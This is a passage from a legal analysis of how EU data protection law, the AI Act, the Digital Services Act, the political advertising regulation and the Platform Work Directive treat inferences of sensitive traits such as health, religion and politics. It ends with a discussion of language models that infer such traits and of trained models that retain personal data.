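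Inferred labels also make a test for bias less accurate. Suppose a fifth of the applicants belong to a minority, and the lender approves 50 per cent of them and 70 per cent of everyone else. A classifier that guesses who belongs to the minority classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly. Only 69 per cent of the people it labels as minority are, so the approval rate for that label is 56 per cent, against 69 per cent for the rest. The measured gap is 13 points instead of 20, and the lender may conclude that its software is fairer than it is. This assumes that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to who gets a loan. If it mostly recognises minority applicants in poor districts, the measured gap could be too wide. A lender that can get reliable answers from volunteers should therefore usually ask them, although their answers are also special category data.

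Article 4a(2) expressly creates no obligation to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty under Article 10, but a company outside that group can avoid the problem by not testing for bias.

### Impact assessments, notice and automated decisions

Even with an exemption, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR before processing special category data on a large scale. The controller must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and plan measures against them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the data protection authority. A company that wrongly treats its scores as ordinary data may skip the assessment and miss its best chance to notice the mistake.

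People also have a right to be told about inferences. Article 13 covers data that a controller collects from the person, and Article 14 covers data it gets in other ways. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a credit score, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that Article 14 includes data the controller generates itself, such as inferences. The shop must therefore tell its customers, normally within a month, that it holds estimates of their health, what it uses them for and who receives them.

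Under one exception to Article 14, controllers need not give notice where a law expressly provides for obtaining the data and protects the person's interests. MLex's *EU's top court clarifies information duty under GDPR in Covid certificate case* (2024) reports that this exception also covers data that controllers generate themselves. The exception applies to an authority that issues certificates under a statute, but not to a shop that uses a model to infer pregnancy. The shop must still give notice, but it only has to name the kind of data it holds, so its letter need not reveal a pregnancy to a family member who opens it.

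Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. A company may normally make them if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on special category data, Article 22(4) requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in either case. An insurer therefore cannot justify using an automated health prediction just because it needed one to offer someone a policy.

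This restriction also applies to companies that only supply scores. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* in 2023 that producing a credit score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to enter into, perform or end a contract. A data broker that sells illness scores to insurers may therefore be making automated decisions, even though it never rejects an applicant. And because data can reveal illness indirectly, a lender may need explicit consent to use software that reads payments to clinics and pharmacies in applicants' bank statements, even if it considers this an ordinary credit check.

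### Seeing the score and its logic

A person can do little about an inference unless she knows it exists. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her personal data and to information about why it is processed, who receives it and, if it did not come from her, where it came from. For automated decisions under Article 22, she can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had rated her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy. It told her that it had given certain sociodemographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score suggesting that her credit standing was very good. The referring court suspected that the phone company had used a different assessment.

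The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computing step is enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed such counterfactual explanations in 2017. A flagged customer might learn, for instance, that she would not have been flagged if she had not bought a sharps container.

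The Court treated access to the score separately. If Dun & Bradstreet had withheld the profile it actually used, CK could obtain it under the general right of access. A company that considers its explanation a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally excluded access where disclosure would endanger business secrets.

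The Court recognised the right to an explanation for automated decisions under Article 22, a limit that matters for many sensitive inferences. Using a party affinity label only to decide who receives a leaflet is probably not significant enough to count. The resident can see her label and ask who bought it, but it is unclear whether she can also demand to know why she got it.

Even the right to see the data can take years to enforce. Meta gave Schrems a tool to download the data it considered relevant, but the Austrian Supreme Court ordered it to give him all his data within 14 days, along with the purposes of processing, the recipients and the sources. Schrems received 500 euros in damages, and noyb puts the cost of the eleven-year litigation at more than 200,000 euros.

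### Correcting a probability

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. This works well for a misspelt name, but less well when the shop's classifier has flagged a customer, with a recorded probability of 0.32, for an illness they do not have.

Some complaints about a score are straightforward. If a flatmate made the purchases, the shop should correct the history and run the classifier again. If only 20 per cent of the customers with a score of 0.32 turn out to have the illness, the scores are miscalibrated, and the shop should correct all of them.

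But suppose the purchases are hers and the score is perfectly calibrated. About a third of customers with her score have the illness, and she is not one of them. The score was a sound estimate based on what the shop knew, so there is arguably nothing to correct.

The best guidance comes from *Nowak*, the examination script case, in which the Court of Justice held that accuracy depends on why the controller keeps the data. A candidate cannot use the right to rectification to correct wrong answers, because the script is meant to record what they knew on the day. An examiner's comments would be inaccurate if they did not reflect what the examiner thought, or if somebody had mixed up the scripts.

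On that reasoning, "0.32" accurately records what the classifier calculated in March, but it becomes inaccurate, or at least incomplete, once the customer has given the shop better evidence and the shop uses the score in place of knowledge about her health. Correcting the score then means recalculating it with the new evidence. If she sends a negative result from a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 95 per cent, the probability falls from 32 to about 2 per cent, and the shop can no longer defend the old figure as statistically sound.

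The drawback of this solution is that she has to hand over a medical result to correct a guess about her health. The problem is worse for some traits. A man wrongly labelled as gay can write to the company to say that he is straight, but a man labelled correctly has nothing to rectify. If the company knows that only the wrongly labelled complain, it can treat a man's silence as evidence that the label is correct.

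Whether a person can have an inference corrected also depends on the kind of trait. A voter knows her own opinions best, so her account of them should normally outweigh a party affinity based on her age and address. But if the inference is that someone will develop a disease within ten years, neither side can show today that it is wrong. That person may get at most a supplementary statement beside the score, which Article 16 allows for incomplete data and which a buyer of the list is free to ignore.

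### Erasure and objection

Erasure is usually a better remedy than rectification. Under Article 17, a controller must delete data it has processed unlawfully. If the shop had no exemption for its illness flags, a customer can have hers deleted without saying whether it is accurate. Rectification matters mainly where the controller, such as a hospital, may lawfully keep the inference.

Deleting a flag does not prevent the shop from creating it again, because the shop still has the purchase history and the classifier. To prevent that, the customer needs the right to object. Under Article 21, she can object to direct marketing and any related profiling at any time, without giving reasons, and the shop must stop. For other purposes, the right applies only if the controller relies on legitimate interests or a public task, and the controller may continue if it shows compelling grounds. If the processing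 is based on consent, she can withdraw her consent instead.

Anyone in Austrian Post's database could have stopped being scored by using their right to object to marketing. But few people object to a score they have never heard of, and one person's objection does not stop the scoring of her neighbours.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that the GDPR's rights gave people a fair amount of control over the data used in an analysis but very little over its conclusions. They called inferences "economy class" personal data. Their main evidence was Court of Justice case law, especially *YS*, in which the Court had refused to treat an official's legal analysis as personal data that the applicant could inspect and correct. Anyone who wanted to dispute an assessment had to rely on other areas of law, and often no such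 law covered decisions by private companies.

"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposes a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputation, or are hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, the controller would have to justify it by explaining why the source data are an acceptable basis, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person concerned could later challenge the inference as unreasonable.

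Under this right, the shop would have to disclose that two thirds of the people it flags as having the illness do not have it. The shop would also have to explain why someone who buys groceries should expect it to look for diseases in her receipts. She could get this justification before suffering any harm, and without proving that the flag was wrong about her.

One objection is that reliability is the wrong thing to encourage. A shop told that its classifier is too inaccurate can improve it by collecting more data, and a correct pregnancy prediction is more intrusive than a mistaken one. Wachter and Mittelstadt can answer that a reliable inference must still be acceptable. But that answer depends mostly on what "acceptable" means, and an insurer and its customers will disagree about that. The proposal does not say whose view a judge should follow.

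Companies would also object that such justifications expose their methods, and Wachter and Mittelstadt identified trade secrets as a barrier. This objection is weaker since *Dun & Bradstreet*, because a court or authority can examine the secret and decide what the person may see. The GDPR already requires processing to be fair, accurate and limited to what is necessary, so regulators could demand most of these justifications without a new right. But a new right would let the person take the initiative, as Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted, instead of leaving it to the regulator.

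Later case law has closed part of the gap. The Austrian courts treated a purely statistical score as personal data. The Court of Justice held that Article 9 covers false conclusions, extended the rules on automated decisions to companies that supply scores, and recognised a right to an explanation of those decisions. For sensitive traits, the law now goes further than the proposal in one respect, because even a reasonable inference is unlawful without an exemption.

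No court has required a controller to justify an inference to the person before drawing it. An impact assessment contains some of the same reasoning, but the GDPR does not require the controller to publish it or show it to anyone affected. The Court of Justice has also not decided how reliable a score must be before a company may use it. Protection is weakest for traits outside Article 9, such as income or impulsiveness. If a betting company's model labels someone as impulsive and no significant automated decision follows, she can see the label and object to the company's marketing, but she has no clear right to make the company explain the label.

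## European laws that ban particular inferences or uses

Explicit consent lifts the GDPR's ban on inferring sensitive traits. Between 2022 and 2024, the European Union adopted four laws under which consent has much less effect, or none. The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive ban certain inferences and use their own lists of traits. The Digital Services Act and a regulation on political advertising restrict how companies may use profiles. Both rely on the GDPR's list, which is in Article 9, so any dispute about that article's scope also affects them.

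### Traits read from faces, voices and bodies

Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act prohibits systems that sort individual people by their biometric data to infer their race, their sexual orientation or sex life, their politics, their religion or philosophical beliefs, or whether they belong to a trade union. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 to companies that sell or use such systems. Since August 2025, national authorities have been able to impose fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, well above the GDPR's maximum.

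The ban fills a gap in Article 9, whose biometric category covers only data used to identify someone. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published two days after the ban took effect, notes that the AI Act's definition of biometric data has no such condition. A program that guesses race from faces can therefore breach the ban without identifying anyone. The guidelines are the fullest interpretation so far, but *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means.

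The Commission gives two examples of prohibited systems that analyse photos people have uploaded to a social network. One guesses their political orientation to send them political messages, and the other guesses their sexual orientation to choose advertisements. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists further examples from the Commission's guidelines, including systems that "claim" to infer race from a voice or religion from tattoos or facial features. The word "claim" suggests that a system can be illegal even if it does not work. This is sensible, since nobody should be able to defend such a system by proving that it is inaccurate.

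This provision does not ban sorting people by eye or skin colour, because these are physical traits and not the listed ones. Clothes and accessories, "such as scarfs or crosses", are not biometric data. The ban therefore does not cover inferring religion from a cross on a necklace, though it may cover inferring it from a cross tattooed on an arm. Nor does it cover a program that labels women in headscarves as Muslim, although that program would be right far more often than one that infers religion from face shape. One defence of this distinction is that people can take off a scarf but cannot change their face. But nobody should have to take off a headscarf to avoid being labelled, and women labelled this way would have to rely on the GDPR.

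Article 5(1)(g) does not list health, so it does not cover software that checks a caller's voice for signs of Parkinson's disease, whether a hospital or an insurer uses it. The legislature may have left health out to allow medical diagnosis, but it could have done that with an exception for medical use, as it did for emotion recognition. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that biometric systems that infer other traits protected by Article 9 of the GDPR are "high-risk" under the Act. The main duties for such systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the main legal barrier for the insurer is Article 9, which allows the processing if the caller explicitly consents.

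There are three ways out of the ban:

- Categorisation does not count if it is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. The Commission's example is a filter that lets shoppers preview a product on their own face or body.
- Companies may label or filter biometric datasets they have acquired lawfully, for instance to check that training data represent different ethnic groups.
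- Police may categorise biometric data, for example by sorting images of child abuse by scars or tattoos to identify victims.

The AI Act's ban has no exception for consent. The Future of Privacy Forum sees a possible conflict with the GDPR, because the GDPR allows some processing that the AI Act forbids, and the AI Act is not supposed to affect the GDPR. The two laws probably don't conflict, however. Explicit consent lifts the GDPR's own prohibition but does not entitle anyone to process the data, so a company can comply with both laws by not analyzing people's faces.

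### Emotions at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f), which took effect on the same day, prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 9 of the GDPR does not list emotions, so this ban protects information about emotions that the GDPR treats as sensitive only when it concerns health.

The European Commission reads "emotions" broadly, to include intentions and an angry attitude. Concluding from an employee's smile that she is happy is emotion recognition, but only recording that she smiled is not. A call centre may not track its agents' anger through their voices, but this provision does not stop it from tracking callers' anger. The ban also protects job applicants and self-employed workers. Schools may not infer pupils' interest to measure their attention, but they may use eye tracking to check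 whether someone is looking at a crib sheet during an online exam.

The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work has a narrow medical exception, which covers treatment with certified medical devices but does not let employers check staff for burnout or depression. The safety exception protects life and health, not property, so a shop cannot use theft to justify inferring its cashiers' emotions. The Commission does not consider pain, fatigue or illness to be emotions. The ban therefore prevents an employer from using a camera to detect sadness but not influenza, which is left to the GDPR.

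The most important limit on the ban in Article 5(1)(f) is the Commission's view that it covers only inferences from biometric data. The article does not mention biometric data. The Commission takes this condition from the Act's definition of "emotion recognition system", a term the ban does not use. On this reading, the ban covers software that infers stress from the rhythm of an employee's typing but not software that infers it from the words she types. The Commission reasonably wanted the ban to match the Act's other rules on emotion recognition, but a court could well disagree with its reading. The ban was limited to work and education because of the imbalance of power there, and an employee whose messages are scored for anger is no better placed to refuse than one whose biometric data is analysed.

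Consent does not lift this ban either. But the Commission accepts emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, as long as the results do not reach the human resources department and cannot affect her assessment or promotion.

### Advertisements on online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies later, when a company uses a profile to choose an advertisement. Under Article 26(3), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, online platforms may not show users advertisements "based on profiling" that uses special categories of personal data. The rule has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to others since February 2024, with an exemption for small companies. It covers only services that publish what their users provide, such as social networks and marketplaces. A shop that sells only its own goods is not covered, so it could email pram advertisements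 to customers it believes to be pregnant without breaching Article 26(3).

The European Data Protection Board published its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* for consultation in September 2025. According to Pinsent Masons' *‘Rigid’ guidelines impact online platform advertising*, the Board considers that the ban applies even if users explicitly consent. The wording supports this, since Article 26(3) of the DSA refers to the categories in Article 9(1) of the GDPR but does not mention the exemptions in Article 9(2). A user with diabetes who wants advertisements for glucose monitors therefore cannot opt in to being profiled for them. The platform can still show them beside a post about diabetes, because matching an advertisement to a post requires no profile of the user.

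The ban's scope depends on how courts read Article 9. The Court of Justice reads "reveal" broadly, so website visits and medicine orders can be special category data, as well as express statements about a person. A platform that predicts who will click on a pram advertisement may therefore breach the DSA if the browsing records it feeds into its model reveal a pregnancy, even if no field is labelled "pregnant". If only express statements counted, a platform could avoid the ban by renaming its segments.

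But a broad reading restricts platforms much more under the DSA than under the GDPR. If "interested in Middle Eastern food" reveals ethnic origin, the GDPR requires the platform to ask for consent, whereas the DSA requires it to stop using the segment for advertising. Under the rule in *Meta*, one sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under Article 9. Applying that rule to the DSA might end profile-based advertising on any platform that cannot separate sensitive data from the rest. The Court may hesitate to do this, because it laid down the rule for a law that allows the processing with consent, and the DSA has no such exception.

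The ban covers only advertisements. A platform that infers a user's politics and uses the result to rank ordinary posts in her feed must satisfy the GDPR, but not Article 26(3).

Enforcement has so far come mostly from complaints. EDRi's *Civil society complaint raises concern that LinkedIn is violating DSA* describes a complaint that the digital rights network and three partners sent to the Commission in February 2024. They suspected that LinkedIn let advertisers target people by sensitive traits through the groups those people had joined. The Commission asked LinkedIn for information, and in June 2024 the company stopped offering targeting by group membership in the EU, without a ruling on whether joining a group reveals a belief.

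The complaint against X went further and relied on research by the organisation AI Forensics, according to Agence Europe's *Nine civil society organisations urge European Commission to open a new investigation*. The researchers had searched the public archive of advertisements that the DSA requires X to keep. CDT's *Joint Statement against Xs Sensitive Ads Targeting* (2025) reports that major brands and public and financial institutions had targeted advertisements by what appeared to be political opinions, sexual orientation, religious beliefs and health conditions. The archive records the criteria advertisers selected, which is good evidence that they used them but doesn't establish whether each one revealed a trait. The Commission fined X 120 million euros in December 2025, but the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, attributes the fine to breaches of transparency duties, including shortcomings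 in advertising transparency. The ban on sensitive profiling is hard to enforce if the archive is unreliable.

### Political advertising

Most of Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025, according to MEMO 98's *[TTPA] Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising*. Recital 6, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, mentions targeting based on "observed and inferred personal data" that reveal political opinions.

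The regulation binds every controller that uses personal data to target or deliver political advertisements online, whether or not it runs a platform. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the controller must have collected the data from the person concerned, must have that person's explicit and separate consent to political advertising, and must not use special category data for profiling. Controllers also may not target anyone known to be at least a year below voting age. A party's newsletter to its own members and subscribers is exempt if the party uses only the data they supplied and does not select among them any further.

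Consent is therefore necessary but does not lift the ban on sensitive profiling. The first condition may also bar targeting based on any inference, sensitive or not. In *Másdi* (C-169/23), its 2024 judgment on Covid certificates, the Court of Justice treated data that a controller generates itself as not collected from the person. If the same distinction applies here, a campaign cannot target people by inferred income, even though Article 9 does not cover income.

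The largest sellers of advertising chose to leave the EU market for political advertisements. Google announced in November 2024 that it would withdraw before the regulation applied, complaining among other things that the definition of political advertising was too broad. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would stop selling political, electoral and social-issue advertisements in the EU from October, calling the requirements unworkable. Their withdrawal ended this form of targeting on their services more thoroughly than the regulation required, but it also stopped charities and small parties from buying untargeted advertisements from them.

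Austrian Post inferred people's party affinities without asking them. If a party used those affinities to target online advertising, they would fail all three conditions. But the parties used them to decide who got material by post, and the targeting rules cover only online advertising, so the case would still be decided under the GDPR.

Data protection authorities supervise these targeting rules, but some lack the staff to do so. The head of Austria's Datenschutzbehörde, which fined Austrian Post, lists new duties under the AI Act, the political advertising regulation and the Platform Work Directive in the authority's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026). He also reports budget cuts and a marked rise in complaints, and warns that the authority cannot manage the new work without more money and staff.

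### Workers who get jobs through apps

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, contains the most direct ban on inference in EU law. It covers companies that use automated systems to organise people's work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and food delivery services. Under Article 7(1)(e) they may not use those systems to process "any personal data" to infer a worker's:

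- health, including disability, chronic illness and HIV status
- emotional or psychological state
- sexual orientation or sex life
- race, ethnic origin or migration status
- membership of a trade union
- political opinions, religion or philosophical beliefs.

This wording avoids most of the difficulties of Article 9. A platform breaches the rule once it processes a courier's routes to infer his religion, regardless of whether the routes reveal it, how likely the inference is to be correct or whether the platform stored it. But the rule depends on the platform's purpose. A model that predicts which couriers will turn down evening jobs during Ramadan could sort many of them by religion even if nobody set out to infer it.

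Article 7(1)(d) bans platforms from processing personal data to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union or taking part in collective action. Article 9 protects union membership, but a courier who is considering a strike may not belong to a union. Article 7 also bans platforms from processing any data on workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, and from collecting data about them while they are not working or offering to work.

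Article 7 protects the self-employed as well as employees, and it applies from the start of recruitment. It has no exceptions for medical purposes, safety or consent. According to Recital 39, workers often cannot refuse consent without harming their contract, so platforms should not rely on it for any personal data. Platforms must also seek workers' views on data protection impact assessments and give the assessments to workers' representatives, which the GDPR does not require. Data protection authorities enforce these rules and can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum.

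However, a ban on inference does not cover every system that harms the people it is meant to protect. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna against the delivery company Deliveroo. Deliveroo's system gave workers less access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. It penalized every absence alike, so it did not need to infer illness or union activity. The court found the practice unlawful because of its effect on workers who had been ill or on strike.

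A directive also gives workers no rights against a private company until their country has turned it into national law. The deadline was 2 December 2026. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian article based on a survey by the news site EUobserver, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the Directive. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark.

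On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). It can take countries that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany 34 million euros in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers. Until Germany implements the directive on gig workers, a courier in Berlin whose platform tries to predict strikes has to rely on the GDPR and German employment law.

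### How the bans compare

| Law | What triggers it | Traits covered | Effect of consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 | Source data or a label that reveals a listed trait | The full list in Article 9(1) | Explicit consent lifts the ban |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(g) | The act of sorting individuals by biometric data to infer a trait | Race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation, but not health | None |
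| AI Act, Article 5(1)(f) | The act of inferring emotions at work or in education, from biometric data on the Commission's reading | Emotions and intentions | None |
| DSA, Article 26(3) | Use of special category data in profiling for advertisements on a platform | The full list in Article 9(1) | None, in the Board's view |
| Regulation 2024/900 | Use of personal data to target political advertisements online | The full list for the profiling ban; any personal data for the other conditions | Required, but does not lift the profiling ban |
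| Platform Work Directive, Article 7 | The act of processing any data to infer a trait or predict the exercise of rights | Most of the GDPR's list, plus migration status, disability and emotional or psychological state | None |

Some practices fall outside all of these rules. Suppose a warehouse company runs its employees' chat messages through software that scores how discontented each employee is and how likely each is to support a strike. The AI Act's ban on inferring union membership covers only inferences from biometric data, and written words are not biometric data. The Commission reads the Act's ban on inferring emotions as having the same limit. The DSA and the political advertising regulation do not apply because there is no advertisement. The Platform Work Directive does not apply because the company employs its staff directly and is not a digital labour platform.

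That leaves Article 9 of the GDPR, which may or may not apply. It covers data about health and union membership, but discontent is not an illness, and workers can support a strike without belonging to a union. A court might still find that a high score reveals union membership, especially if most strikers at the warehouse are members, or that willingness to strike is a political opinion. If the court found neither, the company could try to justify the scores by its legitimate interests. A food delivery platform that scored its couriers this way would breach three parts of Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive, at least in the four countries that met the deadline for implementing it. If the warehouse looked for discontent in its employees' faces instead of their messages, it would breach the AI Act.

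## Language models and other AI systems that infer sensitive facts

A shop's classifier predicts a trait that somebody chose in advance, but a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can guess a stranger's religion or illness even though nobody trained it to. It learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and in doing so it learns which details tend to go with which kinds of people. Sensitive facts can appear in its training text, in the trained model, in its processing of a question, in the data it stores about a user and in its answers to one person about another. The legislature wrote Article 9 without any of this in mind, and the article applies much more clearly to some of these cases than to others.

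### How much models can infer

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked nine language models to infer eight traits, including age, income and place of birth, from the Reddit comments of 520 users. In the paper's example, a user complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that the user lives in Melbourne, which is known for that manoeuvre. GPT-4 was the most accurate model, with 85.5 per cent of its first guesses correct. After the researchers ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool that removed place names, GPT-4 still inferred location correctly 55 per cent of the time, down from 86 per cent.

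None of the eight traits is on the Article 9 list. The researchers produced the "correct" answers by reading the comments themselves, and they kept only the answers they were fairly certain of. The experiment therefore measured how often a model agreed with a careful human about people whose traits a human could infer from their comments. It is weaker evidence of how much an average person's writing reveals.

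*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who donated them along with details of their age, gender and country. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, first removed messages in which users openly described themselves, then guessed these traits from the remaining messages. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of the model's guesses for a group that are right with the share of the group's members it finds.

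| Trait | Always guessing the commonest answer | Simpler statistical model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also tested two traits that Article 9 protects. The model scored 0.71 for religion and 0.52 for voting preference, but always guessing the most common answer could score about as well. If 80 per cent of the participants were Hindu, roughly the share in India's population, always guessing "Hindu" would also score 0.71. If two thirds had voted the same way, always guessing that vote would score about 0.53. The participants' YouTube searches gave a more convincing 0.83 for religion, because people search for particular prayers and rituals. The study is therefore weak evidence that chats reveal how people vote, although its evidence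 that they reveal where people live is strong.

The model's errors followed stereotypes. It tended to treat technical questions as a sign that the person asking was a man, and it classified 165 of the 360 women as men. Gender is not on Article 9's list either, but a model that infers ethnicity or religion from stereotypes will produce many false labels. Under the *Meta* judgment, Article 9 covers false labels too.

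*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) tested what a model could infer from 240 synthetic conversations. The model's first guess was right for 74.6 per cent of the mental-health traits it inferred, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.3 per cent. Accuracy may be lower for real patients.

### Sensitive facts in the training text

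Developers train language models on web pages, books and posts, which contain many details about people's illnesses and beliefs. Under the "en bloc" rule in *Meta*, a whole dataset falls under Article 9 if it contains even one sensitive item that cannot be separated from the rest. Taken literally, the rule would prohibit training on such text without an exemption that covers everyone mentioned in it.

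The European Data Protection Board did not say whether this is the law when the Irish authority asked it how the GDPR applies to AI models. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) accepts that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for training under Article 6, but paragraph 17 states that the opinion does not analyse the processing of special category data. The opinion repeats the en bloc rule, notes that the exemption for data people have made public applies only if they clearly intended to publish it, and tells authorities to take both points into account. It does not say which exemption a developer could use for data about people who never published anything about themselves.

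The most promising defence for developers comes from *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a case about search engines. Four people had asked Google to remove links from the results for their names. One link led to an article that identified a man as public relations officer of the Church of Scientology, a position he had since left. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google is responsible for connecting a page with a name, not for the page itself, so it has to examine a link only after the person concerned asks it to. It must then normally remove the link, unless an exemption applies and other people's freedom of information makes the link strictly necessary.

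The Higher Regional Court of Cologne reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it refused a consumer organisation's application for an urgent ban on Meta's AI training plans. Meta had announced that it would train its models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts and comments unless they objected. The court held that Meta could rely on legitimate interests under Article 6.

According to heise's *Cologne ruling*, the court held that users who post sensitive facts about themselves in a public account or post have manifestly made them public, since the average user must know that anyone can see them and even find them with a search engine. For sensitive facts about other people, the court assumed that the ban needs "activation", meaning that it applies only once the person concerned asks for their data to be removed from the post or the training data. The judges were not entirely sure about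 this second point.

The first half of this reasoning is easier to defend, although it sets a lower standard than the explicit choice that the Court of Justice required in 2023, because a user may know that her posts are public without having chosen to make them public.

The second half has a sound practical basis. Meta was not trying to find out who had cancer, and no developer can ask permission from everyone whom a friend has mentioned in a post. But the comparison with search engines is imperfect. The man in the Scientology article could find the link by searching for his own name. A woman whose friend congratulated her on finishing chemotherapy may never have seen the post, and cannot tell whether it is in the training data. Removing one fact from a trained model is also much harder than removing a link, which Google can do in seconds. And the court held in *Meta* that the ban applies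 whatever the purpose of the processing, which counts against an exception for companies that have no interest in the sensitive facts.

The legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch is much harsher in *AI hot mess*. She objects that the court let Meta process special category data on the basis of legitimate interests, which Article 9 does not allow. This is not quite fair for users' own posts, where the court did apply an exemption, but it is fair for data about everyone else, where the court found no exemption and narrowed the ban instead. Pesch also points out that Meta offers people no way to object to the use of data about them that others have posted, so it is unclear how they would "activate" anything. She also worries that the judgment never mentions Llama, Meta's general-purpose model. Other companies could use such a model to make hiring decisions, for example, and sensitive data in its training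 text could then produce unforeseen biases.

The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the ruling convincing and in line with the Board's opinion. The ruling may be in line with the opinion on legitimate interests, but the opinion contains no assessment of Article 9 for the court to agree with.

The ruling also carries limited weight. The court made only a "preliminary and summary examination", as quoted in heise's *Urgent decision*, and Digital Policy Alert describes the judgment as final only for the expedited proceedings. Meta began training on 27 May, four days after the decision. A Dutch foundation then asked the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein to stop the training, but the court dismissed the application in August 2025 because the foundation had waited too long for the matter to be urgent. The exemption for AI development proposed in the Digital Omnibus would be a tidier solution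 than asking judges to derive an exemption from a case about search results.

### What the trained model retains

A trained model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's predictions. It does not store its training text as documents. Companies have often argued that the parameters are not personal data, and that the GDPR therefore stops applying once training ends.

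*Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) explained why a trained model can itself count as personal data. In one example, researchers examined a model that calculated doses of an anticoagulant from patients' characteristics, including genetic markers. Someone who had the model and some demographic information about a patient in the training data could work backwards to estimate the patient's markers. Another kind of attack shows only whether a person was in the training data, but if the model was trained on hospital discharges, that reveals that the person was a patient. The paper compared models vulnerable to these attacks to a dataset in which the controller has replaced names with codes, which remains personal data under the GDPR. It was cautious about the practical danger because nobody had documented an attack outside research.

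The EDPB largely accepted the argument. In its view, a developer can call a model anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data about people in the training data, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, considering all the means reasonably likely to be used. Authorities have to decide this for each model. The Hamburg authority had argued in 2024 that language models contain no personal data, but its head gave up this position at the Cologne hearing, according to Pesch, who relies on two people who attended.

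If a model fails the test and retains somebody's diagnosis, storing the model is processing health data. This would affect the developer and every company that downloads a copy. The opinion does not draw that conclusion, but it seems hard to avoid without reasoning like the Cologne court's.

A model can learn that people who buy sharps containers often have diabetes. Because this general pattern is not about anyone in particular, Article 9 becomes relevant only when somebody applies the pattern to a person.

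### Stored chats and memories

People tell chatbots a lot about themselves. Zaman and Garimella used a model to classify the 1.24 million donated messages, and it labelled about a third as containing personal information. It labelled roughly 23,000 messages as concerning physical or mental health and 13,000 as concerning religion. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) mentions an argument that web histories should count as special category data because they can be expected to reveal latent sensitive facts. The argument is stronger for chat histories, because users state many of these facts outright. A provider that keeps chat histories will generally need an Article 9 exemption even if it infers nothing from them.

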